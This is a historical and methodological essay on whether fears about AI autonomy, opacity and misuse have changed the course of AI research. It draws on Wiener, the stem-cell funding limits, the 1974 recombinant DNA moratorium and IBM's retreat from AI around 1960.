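# Whether fears about AI autonomy and misuse have shaped the direction of AI research

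## The question, the three fears and the background needed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to build machines able to do what takes intelligence in people, such as understanding language, learning, reasoning and solving problems. Critics have objected to it on moral and social grounds since the 1950s, and historians disagree about whether their objections affected the research. The US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, thought they did. The AI chapter of its history of public support for computing, *Funding a Revolution* (1999), says that the field was controversial for its social, ethical and philosophical implications, and that this controversy had affected both the funding of AI and the objectives of many research programs.

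The council made this causal claim in one sentence and gave no example. The rest of the chapter attributes changes in research funding mostly to what the military wanted, which programs worked and what outside reviewers thought of the results. The council also acknowledged that it had relied on published accounts and interviews and had taken little from the records of researchers and funding agencies, where one would look for the motive behind a decision. The claim may well be right, but the chapter does not establish it.

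"Controversy" also covers disputes that don't involve fear. A philosopher who denies that a machine could ever think disagrees with AI researchers but has no reason to be afraid of them. Testing the claim therefore requires first specifying which worries count.

### Autonomy, opacity and misuse

Three fears about AI recur from the 1940s onwards. The fear of autonomy is that machines will act, decide or displace people beyond human control, in the extreme case causing human extinction. The fear of opacity is that nobody can see or explain why a machine reached its decision. The fear of misuse is that people will use AI for harm, for instance in surveillance, weapons or fraud.

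Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had put all three fears into print by 1960, though he never held them all with equal force at the same time. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and misuse troubled him first. In 1947 he wrote that there was only "a very slight hope" that the new field would do more good than it did to concentrate power. The following year a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed Wiener's book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would use data on production, markets and average human psychology to work out the state's best move. Wiener (1950) took up the friar's idea in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He thought the machine itself was far too crude to take control of humanity, but he feared that "a human being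 or a block of human beings" would use such machines to tighten their hold on everybody else.

Ten years later he was much less calm. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what its maker put in. His evidence was a checkers program. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up several factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, with fixed weights. A learning program also reviews past games and shifts the weights towards those that would have gone with winning. The programmer chooses the factors but not the final weights, and so doesn't choose the strategy. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of play and training, such programs could beat the people who had written them.

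He added that a machine that works faster than people can follow may do its damage before anyone knows there is a reason to switch it off. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The same article contains an early statement of the fear of opacity. Wiener wrote that automatic programming removes from the designer's and operator's minds "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine comes to its conclusions. He thought this was what made autonomy dangerous, because a person may have the power to stop a machine but lack the information he needs to know that he should. He compared the situation to ataxia, an illness in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are.

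But a system can raise one of these fears without another. A program that rejects loan applications for reasons nobody can reconstruct is opaque, yet entirely under its owner's control. A list of forbidden words is easy to understand, but a censor can still misuse it. People with different fears are also likely to want different things from researchers. Someone afraid of opacity will want more work on explaining machines, while someone afraid of misuse may want researchers to avoid certain work, or at least not do it for certain customers.

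### *Fortune*'s list of 1964

By the mid-1960s these worries were familiar enough for the business magazine *Fortune* to classify them. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, grouped them all under three major fears. The first was that computers would cause more unemployment than free enterprise could cope with. The second was that they would become so intelligent that most people would sink to a humiliatingly inferior role. The third was that their neat, clean decisions would tempt people to stop making important decisions themselves, including moral ones.

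Unemployment belongs under the fear of autonomy, because that fear covers machines that displace people as well as machines that disobey them. The fit is a little loose, since an employer who replaces ten clerks with a computer fully controls the computer. Nobody controls the combined effect of many such choices. Burck dismissed the fear of unemployment, attributing it to columnists and "offbeat groups", and predicted that history would remember the computer for keeping the American economy growing. Wiener took the opposite view in *God & Golem, Inc.*, published the same year, calling unemployment from automation no longer conjectural.

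The fear of autonomy, in its plainest form, is that machines will surpass people. Burck found researchers divided on whether they would. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, expected that a program would one day do practically everything a human brain can. Arthur Samuel of IBM thought people would stay ahead, because a machine can do nothing until somebody understands the task well enough to show it how to proceed. Samuel had written IBM's checkers program and regularly lost to it. That achievement alarmed Wiener but reassured Samuel, so people's fears shouldn't be inferred directly from the state of the technology.

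The fear that people will abdicate their decisions is harder to place because it involves both autonomy and opacity. Machines end up deciding, but people hand the decisions to them, partly because they cannot see what the machines have left out. Burck took his illustration from an article in *Science* by the psychologist Arthur Kobler and David Johnson, who worked at the University of Washington. In it, engineers let a computer plot the route of a new highway from physical factors, and the answer looks complete even though the calculation ignores whether the road will be ugly. Johnson and Kobler also worried that military systems would react too quickly for the officers nominally in charge to exercise any judgment.

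Burck's list does not include misuse in the sense of deliberate harm. Johnson and Kobler were concerned about misusing computers, but they meant people trusting the machine with the wrong questions. Later lists do include deliberate harm. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks (including effects on jobs and on people's capacity to decide for themselves). All three of Burck's fears fit these categories, two of them under systemic risks.

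Burck found Johnson and Kobler's case one-sided, although he thought only fools would ignore it, and he wrote that nobody could shelve the computer any more than the telescope or the steam engine. Sixty years later, *Fortune*'s AI editor made him seem rather more worried than he was. In *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI*, Kahn (2024) quoted the line about abdicating decisions as Burck's own warning, but Burck was describing what other people feared. This is a small mistake, but it is easy to make on a larger scale. An article that describes a fear is evidence that the fear was in circulation, but showing that a laboratory acted on it takes separate evidence.

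### Five possible effects

If fear did reach the laboratories, it could have had any of five effects there.

- Slowdown: less work in a line of research, or later results, than there would otherwise have been. Suppose a university holds up a face-recognition project for two years while a committee argues about surveillance.
- A complete stop: the line of research ends everywhere. Suppose every group that works on imitating living people's voices gives up for fear of fraud, and nobody else takes the work on.
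- Redirection: people, money or methods move from one line of research to another, with or without a slowdown overall. Suppose a medical charity shifts its grants from programs that no doctor can follow to programs whose rules a doctor can read.
- Acceleration: more work, or earlier results. Suppose a defence ministry doubles its AI budget because it is afraid of a rival's autonomous weapons.
- A change of label or publicity, with the research unchanged. Suppose a company renames its "thinking machines" group "decision aids", and on Monday the programmers carry on with the same code.

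A complete stop is very hard to demonstrate. Work that one laboratory drops may continue at another company or agency, or in another country, and a historian who has only the first laboratory's files cannot tell this displacement from a complete stop. Showing a slowdown or an acceleration requires comparing what happened with what would have happened had nobody been afraid (the counterfactual), and no archive records that.

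AI research has certainly changed labels. Burck noted that many researchers shuddered at the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it upset people who thought it sacrilegious to imitate the brain. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that promoters in the 1980s often offered "expert systems" as a less controversial name. Neural network researchers meanwhile worked under headings such as "machine learning" because a rival approach had taken over the name AI, so their change of label had an intellectual cause and owed nothing to fear. All these changes make it harder to measure AI research by counting grants or papers by name, since a fall in the count may partly reflect less use of the phrase "artificial intelligence".

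### The field from 1956 to 2026

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which took place in 1956 with $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation. IBM, an early supporter, became less interested around 1960. The large sums came from the military, especially ARPA (later DARPA), the US Defense Department's research agency. From 1962, ARPA's funding turned a handful of small projects into a major field centred on MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University.

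Most of this research was symbolic, meaning programs manipulated symbols according to explicit rules of logic. Expert systems, the commercial success of the 1980s, stored a specialist's knowledge as a few hundred such rules. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to configure customers' orders, and said it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

Neural networks instead learn by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. They are as old as the field. By the early 1960s the Perceptron, a neural network built by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, was learning to recognise letters. Mainstream computer science then abandoned the approach, and it became widely used again only in the 2010s, as deep learning. Large language models are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text, mainly by predicting what comes next.

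By 2026 companies were selling such models as agents. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes agents as AI systems that have access to tools such as web browsers and perform tasks independently, with less human control. One measure of their ability is the "time horizon", the length of task an agent can complete about half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that the time horizon on software tasks rose from about five hours to about twelve between two models released two and a half months apart, though the second figure had a very wide margin of error. In November OpenAI put the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finish on their own at 46%, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities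 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

AI research has had downturns, including the "AI winters" of reduced funding and interest that writers usually date from 1974 to 1980 and from the late 1980s. The usual explanations are technical causes: a method failed, cost too much or was overtaken by another. Such causes would apply even if nobody feared AI.

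Haigh's Communications of the ACM column *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* disputes that there was a first AI winter, but gives several reasons for AI's difficulties in its early decades. Researchers promised too much. In 1960, for example, Simon declared that machines would be able to take over every human function in organizations in much less than 25 years. Many of the problems researchers had chosen turned out to be mathematically intractable, meaning that the work needed for an exact solution by any known method explodes as the problem grows. AI also needed expensive computers, and it depended on a few government sponsors because it had little to sell to anyone else.

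The explanations for the late 1980s are mostly about expert systems. The AI pioneer John McCarthy called them brittle. A small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless. They also needed constant upkeep, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. The National Research Council adds that cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for LISP machines, which were costly computers built around the programming language AI researchers favoured. It also says that contractors on DARPA's largest AI program of the decade had trouble meeting its milestones.

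None of these reasons rules out fear as a motive. An official who disliked where AI was heading could have cited any of them when cutting a grant, and the budget would look the same whether or not fear was behind the cut.

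## How to separate the effect of fear from technical causes

Nobody can observe how research would have developed if nobody had been afraid, so historians and economists have to estimate it. They have two main ways to do this. One is to examine a single decision and ask which explanation best fits the surviving letters, dates and budgets. The other is to find a similar line of research that nobody feared and use its development to estimate what would have happened to the feared one.

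Technical causes can also explain decisions that are attributed to fear, and the two often work together. An official who already doubts that a machine will work risks little by agreeing with people who say that nobody should build it. In that case, fear may have changed the decision, brought it forward by a year, or only provided a respectable reason for it.

### Five checks

Five checks help tell these possibilities apart. To illustrate them, suppose that in 1975 a university laboratory closed a facial recognition project. Students had protested against it as a surveillance tool, and the program had also been performing badly.

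1. Did the fear come before the decision? If the director stopped buying equipment in March and the first protest took place in June, the protest cannot explain the closure. The reverse order proves much less, since in a year full of protests one of them will precede almost any decision.
2. Do the reasons people gave in private match the ones they gave in public? The director might tell a newspaper that he had listened to his students, when the real trouble was that the program couldn't tell two brothers apart. He might equally blame the budget to avoid offending a sponsor. Blatter, in *Taking terminology and timing seriously*, a paper on case-study methods, counts "confessions" among the typical evidence for a cause. A confession in a letter to a friend is usually worth more than one in a press release.
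3. Did the feared work fall more than equally difficult work that nobody feared? Suppose the laboratory also had a project on reading handwriting, which was about as hard for the computers of the time and frightened no one. If both projects closed in the same month, money or weak results probably closed them.
4. Did somebody else take the work up? If a company hired the staff and carried on, the protest displaced the research without reducing it. And if the company soon succeeded with the same method, the director's complaint that the method was hopeless becomes harder to believe.
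5. What had changed when the work resumed? A project that restarts with faster computers had probably been waiting for them. One that restarts with the old computers, a year after the protesters have graduated, had probably been waiting for that.

### Process tracing

Political scientists call this way of examining a single decision process tracing. They test rival explanations of an event against the traces each should have left. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, sorts the tests by what a pass would prove. An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing doesn't confirm it. In the invented case, the director must at least have known about the protest before he closed the project. Passing a smoking gun test is enough to affirm an explanation, though other causes may have contributed. A smoking gun would be a private memo in which the director says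 he is closing the project because he fears what the police would do with it. Passing a doubly decisive test affirms one explanation and rules out the rest.

Evaluators rarely find doubly decisive evidence, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods. Hoop and smoking gun tests are also often weaker than their names suggest. Mahoney points out that when there is real doubt about such a test, it becomes a "straw in the wind", which counts for or against an explanation but cannot settle it. For example, the memo might be a draft, or its author might have had no say in the closure.

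Bennett notes that these tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if fear ended the project ÷ probability of the evidence if it did not)

The numbers in this example are invented. "Fear ended the project" means here that the project would have continued if nobody had been afraid. A historian starts by giving this a probability of 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3, perhaps because fear caused about a quarter of similar closures. She then finds the private memo in the archive. She judges that 40% of closures caused by fear would leave a memo like this, against 5% of other closures, so the memo is 8 times as likely if fear ended the project. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 8 to 3, which is a probability of 8/11, or about 0.73.

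She then learns that another group in the same building kept working on face recognition for years, using a different method. A director afraid of surveillance would probably have stopped both groups, but one who had lost patience with the first method might well have kept the second group. She judges the second group's survival half as likely if fear ended the project as if technical problems did. The odds that fear ended it fall to 4 to 3, a probability of about 0.57.

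The answer depends heavily on the ratios she chose. If everybody in the laboratory was writing about surveillance that year, fear might make the memo only twice as likely. The two pieces of evidence would then cancel out, leaving her at 0.25, where she began. The second ratio also depends on which rival explanation she compares with fear. If the rival were that no computer in 1975 could recognise faces at all, the other group's survival would count against it and in favour of fear. She must also avoid counting the same evidence twice, for example by treating a copy of the first memo as new evidence.

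Failing to find a memo is weak evidence that fear did not cause the closure. By her estimates, 60% of fear-driven closures and 95% of other closures leave no such memo, so finding none would lower the probability that fear was the cause only from 0.25 to about 0.17. The probability would fall by less if half the laboratory's files had been thrown out.

### Difference-in-differences: American stem-cell research after 2001

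The third check, whether feared work fell more than similar unfeared work, has a statistical form called difference-in-differences:

effect = (feared field after − feared field before) − (comparison field after − comparison field before)

The second subtraction removes whatever affected both fields, such as a general budget cut. The remainder is the effect of the fear if the two fields would otherwise have changed in parallel. Nobody can check that assumption directly, but it is more believable if the fields changed in similar ways beforehand.

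Economists have applied the method to human embryonic stem cell research, whose opponents objected on moral grounds because isolating the cells destroys embryos. The cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on the human cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. He did not restrict private or state funding.

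Whether Bush's policy was a restriction depends on what it is compared with. It was an expansion compared with the past, because the federal government had never before paid for research on these cells. But a year earlier, under President Clinton, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had published rules for funding such work and invited proposals, so scientists got less than they had come to expect.

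Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the size of the effect. They counted separately how often American and foreign scientists cited 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from an NIH report, each year from 1996 to 2007. They did the same for 51 core papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. RNA interference was a good comparison because both fields grew out of American breakthroughs of 1998, biologists thought them about equally important, and a laboratory could not easily switch from one to the other.

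With two regions as well as two fields, the calculation needs one more subtraction:

effect = (change in the US − change elsewhere, for stem cells) − (change in the US − change elsewhere, for RNA interference)

Furman and colleagues also accounted for the calendar year and each core paper's age and general popularity. They estimated that in 2002 and 2003, American research building on the core papers was 59% below the level the comparison predicted (a coefficient of −0.883 on a logarithmic scale, where e^−0.883 ≈ 0.41). From 2004 to 2007 it was 29% below on average, and by 2007 the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance.

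They repeated the calculation with two other comparison groups:

| Comparison group | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core papers on RNA interference | −51% | −59% | −29% |
| Papers printed next to the stem-cell papers in the same journals | −37% | −46% | −23% |
| Core papers on adult and animal stem cells | −28% (could be chance) | −36% | +5% (could be chance) |

Furman and colleagues rejected adult and animal stem cells as their main comparison because the policy could have affected research on those cells too. A scientist who could no longer get money for human embryonic cells might turn to mouse cells instead, and many laboratories used both. American research fell in 2002 and 2003 whichever comparison group they used, but the size of the fall is much less certain than it appears from any one row of the table.

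The fall started too early for Bush's policy to explain it easily. It was already about as steep in 2001 as in any later year, but Bush announced the policy only that August, and a project in this field takes six months to a year to reach print. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the presidential election, which was settled in December 2000, and the new administration did put the proposals sent to the NIH on hold. But if projects stalled in January, most of the missing papers would have been due in the second half of the year. The estimates also show a dip of more than a third in 1999, before the election, though the statistical evidence for it is weak. With only 16 core papers, the estimates for single years are not very reliable, but the fall and recovery over several years are more convincing.

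Much of the recovery came from scientists who worked around the policy. Research at the 25 leading American universities fell by about 33% on average, and at the rest by about 46%. After 2003 the leading universities recovered almost completely. They could raise private money, and Harvard's Stem Cell Institute, founded in 2004, had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 and then showed no further effect. The rules were a burden for scientists without rich donors, because work on new cell lines required a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field".

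A later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), found no overall loss. It counted 1,847 publications in the field itself up to 2010. American scientists had contributed 34%, the same as their share of publications on RNA interference. The study concluded that the policy had mainly moved the research. From about 2007, publications rose in the states that had begun funding the work early, led by California, and fell in states that did not fund it. American scientists wrote papers with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive ones, while the ratio in the comparison fields was 1.5. Vakili and colleagues also cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which scientists described the field as an opportunity because countries such as the United States were holding back. A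 slowdown in one country may therefore have sped up research in others.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so a total for the whole period up to 2010 is mostly papers from after the recovery. Vakili and colleagues themselves report a lag in the early 2000s. Most likely, research fell sharply for about three years and then recovered, with much of the work funded by new sponsors and done in new places.

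Both studies measured the effect of a funding rule, so they cannot show how much the moral objection affected research in other ways, such as through students who avoided the field. Furman and colleagues add that their method works well for an unexpected change with a clear date and a well-defined field, but badly when researchers leave for another subject. Fears about AI have rarely had such a clear date.

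### The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974–75

Biologists gave a much clearer example of fear stopping research a generation earlier, when they paused their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1974 they could use bacteria to copy DNA from almost any organism, and some worried that they would make a harmless microbe dangerous by giving it genes for a toxin, for cancer or for resistance to antibiotics. That April the biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group at MIT, which wrote an open letter asking for a pause. *Science* published the letter on 26 July 1974, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Many scientists protested the pause, but all of them complied.

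The recombinant DNA moratorium does well on most of the five checks. No one disputes that the fear came before the pause. Technical failure does not explain the pause, because the methods were improving fast and that improvement had alarmed people. The pause was also selective. Time's *Doomsday* reported that the group asked colleagues to stop only the experiments it thought most dangerous, namely those with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. If everyone complied, there was no displacement either, but the evidence for full compliance is somewhat narrow. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that the moratorium was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine uses the same two words, so the two sources may not be independent.

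When the research resumed, the fear had not faded and technology had not removed the danger. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, together with lawyers, officials and journalists. Berg admits that they had little data to judge by. Over the objections of some prominent participants, they decided that the work should go ahead under strict guidelines, which the NIH and its counterparts abroad then issued. The fear faded later. Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments without incident, and Berg writes that those who saw no risk are now generally thought to have been right.

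Even here, the participants probably had motives besides fear. Berg says they wanted the science to move forward and did not want others to set the rules. A scientist with no fear of the microbes might have supported a short pause to avoid a law. The meeting also dealt with a narrow danger, leaving out biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg defends these omissions by saying that both issues were still far off.

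Politicians imposed the stem-cell policy on scientists who mostly disagreed with it, and those who could find other money continued their work. In 1974, by contrast, the scientists doing the experiments were the ones who were worried. Their halt was complete for the experiments it covered and lasted about seven months. Berg doubts that the 1974 approach would work for disputes such as the one over stem cells, where people have money at stake or ethical views they cannot reconcile.

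### Forgotten cases and imagined ones

Recombinant DNA is a famous case partly because the research resumed and transformed biology. If scientists had abandoned it for good, few people would remember the research. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, makes this argument about technology in general in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Dangerous weapons that states built, and treaties that failed to stop them, are better known than weapons that nobody built, which get little mention even if a record of them survives. When historians do find such a case, Maas says, they tend to assume that the technology would never have worked and that its sponsors had realized this. They then record a decision made out of fear as a technical one. If Maas is right, people underestimate how often restraint has happened.

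Maas's examples include Edward Teller's unbuilt bomb, planned to be 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and the radiological "death dust" that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up. He also lists the US Defense Department's Strategic Computing program, a large AI effort that ended in the early 1990s. In online comments, Maas has described a longer catalogue of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation. It includes ratings, which he calls subjective, of how strong the restraint was and how relevant it is to AI.

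Maas's 160 cases cover delay and abandonment of every kind, not only those caused by fear. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas also includes early neural networks and explains that computer hardware and funding favoured symbolic AI, which is a technical cause. He says that genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure seems to have decided only "a few cases".

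There is also an opposite bias, because someone who looks for restraint is likely to find it, particularly in cases with several possible causes. Maas writes that electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, found this very implausible and blamed the batteries, whose energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020. Those decades can't explain what drivers bought before the First World War, but the objection is still a good one, because the short range that made electric cars seem unadventurous was a limitation of their batteries. A catalogue that records only buyers' attitudes leaves out this technical cause.

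Some cases are missing from the list because they were forgotten, and some are listed with the wrong cause because people searching for examples saw the cause they hoped to find. Adding more cases wouldn't correct those mistaken causes. Unlike Maas's catalogue, a fairer test would start with a set of technologies chosen without regard to why they succeeded or failed, such as every project a funder supported in a given year, and only then work out what happened to each.

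The similar collection by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, doesn't either, although its definition is stricter. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harm that would not fall directly on them. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then pick promising ones. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that they have investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. The page mentions the AI winters only as a possibility nobody has looked into, under a separate heading for other failures to pursue a profitable technology.

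The three investigated cases are still useful. Geoengineering research was long taboo among climate scientists, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years. The fifth check is to look for a jump like that without any comparable jump in the technology.

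Nuclear power shows how the effect of fear can look like a technical cause. Reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, as usually happens with new technology. From about 1970, public opposition and safety rules raised the cost of each plant and reduced the number built, so engineers had less chance to learn how to build them cheaply. AI Impacts estimates that regulation has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. An electricity company that cancels a reactor today can truthfully give cost as the reason, both in public and in private letters. A historian would have to ask why the cost was so high to find the effect of fear.

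AI Impacts says its main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but it is unclear whether the manufacturers would have earned much more. If no company stood to gain from such trials, none resisted a temptation by not running them.

Some economists think that resistance rarely changes which technologies are developed. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that societies give up a technology only when they have a substitute or when its advantage is slow to arrive. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. The essay also cites simultaneous invention: two men who had never heard of each other discovered the modern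 process for smelting aluminium in 1886. If that is typical, one laboratory's refusal to develop a technology makes little difference, because another will soon develop it. Barnett and colleagues have an interest in this conclusion, since their company, Mechanize, wants to automate whole jobs and the essay ends by advertising for engineers.

Human cloning is an awkward case for Barnett and colleagues. Karpf writes in *The Myth of Technological Inevitability* that between 1997 and 2002 *WIRED* magazine routinely told its readers that cloning was coming and that they should get used to it. Human cloning still hasn't happened. Barnett and colleagues reply that clones would take decades to give anybody an advantage, so one generation is too short a test. That may be true, but it makes their claim hard to refute, because they can say of any abandoned technology that its advantages were slow or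 replaceable.

The disagreement is largely about whether restricted research moves elsewhere. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that new technology comes from a few cities with unusual concentrations of skill and money, and that when regulation stops the work in one of these cities, it typically does not move abroad. Its best example is again nuclear power, since countries that are still building reactors use designs from before 1970. Stem-cell research did move within a few years. One difference is that stem-cell scientists needed a donor and a second laboratory to continue, while reactor designers needed a customer for an entire power station.

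Maas thinks AI is a poor candidate for restraint. In his cases, a country or company was more likely to give up a technology on its own when development was slow and uncertain and there was nothing profitable to sell in the meantime, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. These conditions are missing or weaker in AI, which also lacks many of the features that have made international bans on weapons possible. AI Impacts adds that researchers can work on AI from anywhere and copy a finished system like any other software. But it also notes that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, which gives regulators some leverage.

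That describes AI in the 2020s. In its first decades, the field had little to sell, promised results at some unknown date, and depended on a handful of sponsors. By Maas's criteria, one nervous sponsor could then have stopped a good deal of research, so decisions such as IBM's retreat from AI around 1960 deserve a close look.

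## Company and party archives: IBM around 1960 and Soviet cybernetics

IBM's retreat from AI around 1960 is one of the earliest decisions that writers on the field have blamed on fear. The company had paid for some of the first AI research and had customers who might be frightened by it, and it gave up much of the work within about five years. In the Soviet Union during the same decade, newspapers and philosophers denounced cybernetics, and then the state adopted it. The evidence in both cases combines company or party records with people's recollections long after the events.

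### What IBM's researchers were doing

Nathaniel Rochester was the chief architect of the 701, IBM's first mass-produced scientific computer, and one of the four people who proposed the Dartmouth workshop. From 1955 he led an IBM group that studied pattern recognition, information theory and switching circuits. The group simulated networks of nerve cells on an IBM 704, the 701's successor, to test a theory of how the brain works. Rochester also oversaw three projects that made IBM, for a few years, one of the most important centers of AI research.

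Arthur Samuel's checkers program was the most successful. Besides adjusting the weights in its scoring formula, it recorded the positions it had met and whether they had led to a win or a loss, according to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*. It also saved time by dropping a move as soon as it found one reply that ruined it.

Alex Bernstein's chess program was a much weaker player. It considered seven plausible moves, seven replies to each, and so on for four half-moves, then compared the 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 final positions.

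Herbert Gelernter, a new PhD in physics, joined IBM in September 1956 to write a program that proved theorems in school geometry. The idea came from Marvin Minsky at Dartmouth. A program that works backwards from a theorem comes up with many statements that would help to prove it, most of them false. Gelernter's program first checked each statement against a diagram. If two triangles in the diagram plainly had different shapes, it did not try to prove them congruent.

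The company's enthusiasm did not last. The National Research Council reports that an internal IBM paper of about 1960 "took a strong position against broad support for AI", although work on checkers and chess continued. The council doesn't say who wrote the paper or what arguments it made. Those arguments are the most important missing evidence in the case, because the recommendation could have come from concern that customers were frightened or from a belief that theorem provers would never earn money.

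John McCarthy, who had worked at IBM in the summers of 1955 and 1958, remembered a more complete break. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he wrote that IBM had never been interested in AI but had tolerated it until 1959, then was intolerant of it until about 1983. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he called IBM's attitude "actual hostility" and gave one reason for it, its sales staff's worry that the word "computer" frightened customers. He said of the 1959 decision itself only that "somehow they decided that artificial intelligence was a bad idea".

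### Shareholders and sales executives

Pamela McCorduck gave a fuller explanation in *Machines Who Think*, a 1979 history for which she interviewed many of the pioneers. *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, quotes the two main passages.

IBM let Bernstein use the first 704 for his chess program. Its official reason was that a success would show business people that computers could solve problems as hard as their own. The shareholders were unconvinced, and at a company meeting they demanded that the president, Thomas Watson Jr., explain why IBM was wasting money on games.

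In the other passage, sales executives began to worry that customers would find the machines "so psychologically threatening" that they would refuse to buy them. They responded with a hard-sell campaign that described the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron". The campaign borrowed Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that Charles Babbage's planned calculating machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

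Only the sales executives' complaint involved fear, since shareholders objected to chess as a waste of money. The executives' fear was indirect, because they worried about losing sales if customers feared the machines. McCorduck connects this worry to the advertising, but she doesn't write in either passage that it ended the research. NCCU draws that conclusion, citing a 1993 history by Daniel Crevier for the claim that Watson had had enough.

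The shareholders had a reasonable point about cost. Time's March 1955 cover story, *The Brain Builders*, reported that IBM had orders for 129 large computers and expected nearly $50 million a year in rent from its big machines. That is roughly $390,000 a year per machine, so each hour of chess on a 704 was expensive.

The two complaints may have hurt the research more together than either could have alone. If Watson told shareholders that chess was a step towards machines that could make business decisions, he would alarm the managers who were supposed to rent those machines. If he reassured the managers that the program was only a game, he would confirm what the shareholders suspected. In that case fear took away the best argument for continuing the research, though it did not end the research by itself. This is a guess, and a record of what Watson told the meeting would be a good test of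 it.

### Was fear the reason?

Customers' fear can't by itself explain why IBM turned against AI in 1959, because people had been nervous about computers for at least a decade. The gist of the later campaign was already in the headline of Science News' *Electronic Brains Must Be Told What to Think* (1949). The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) ran a photograph of Thomas Watson Sr., then IBM's president, with a caption saying he "reassures us that machines won't replace mortal scientists". The same year, Time described a dispute among computer experts, some of whom insisted that the machines were mere tools that "do only what they are told". IBM's salesmen did not invent this idea. Many of the people who repeated it had nothing to sell, and Samuel himself believed a version of it.

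IBM then paid for AI research for several years despite this fear, and even used the comparison with brains. The *Time* cover of March 1955 showed Watson Jr. in front of a computer with human features, and IBM ordered reprints of the article. One of these reprints appears in History of Information's *Time's Artzybasheff Anthromorphizes the IBM 702 as a Giant Brain*. The Computer History Museum's *International Business Machines magazine advertisements* include one titled "A 'giant brain' that's strictly business".

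McCarthy's memory of IBM's vocabulary is also doubtful. He thought IBM had stopped using the word "computer" by about 1955 and switched to "data processing machines" because the new name was less frightening. But IBM announced the 701 as an "Electronic Data Processing Machine" in 1952, and one of its advertisements called a later model, the 650, a "business-minded" electronic computer. IBM may well have liked the blander name because it calmed people, but it didn't adopt the name in response to AI.

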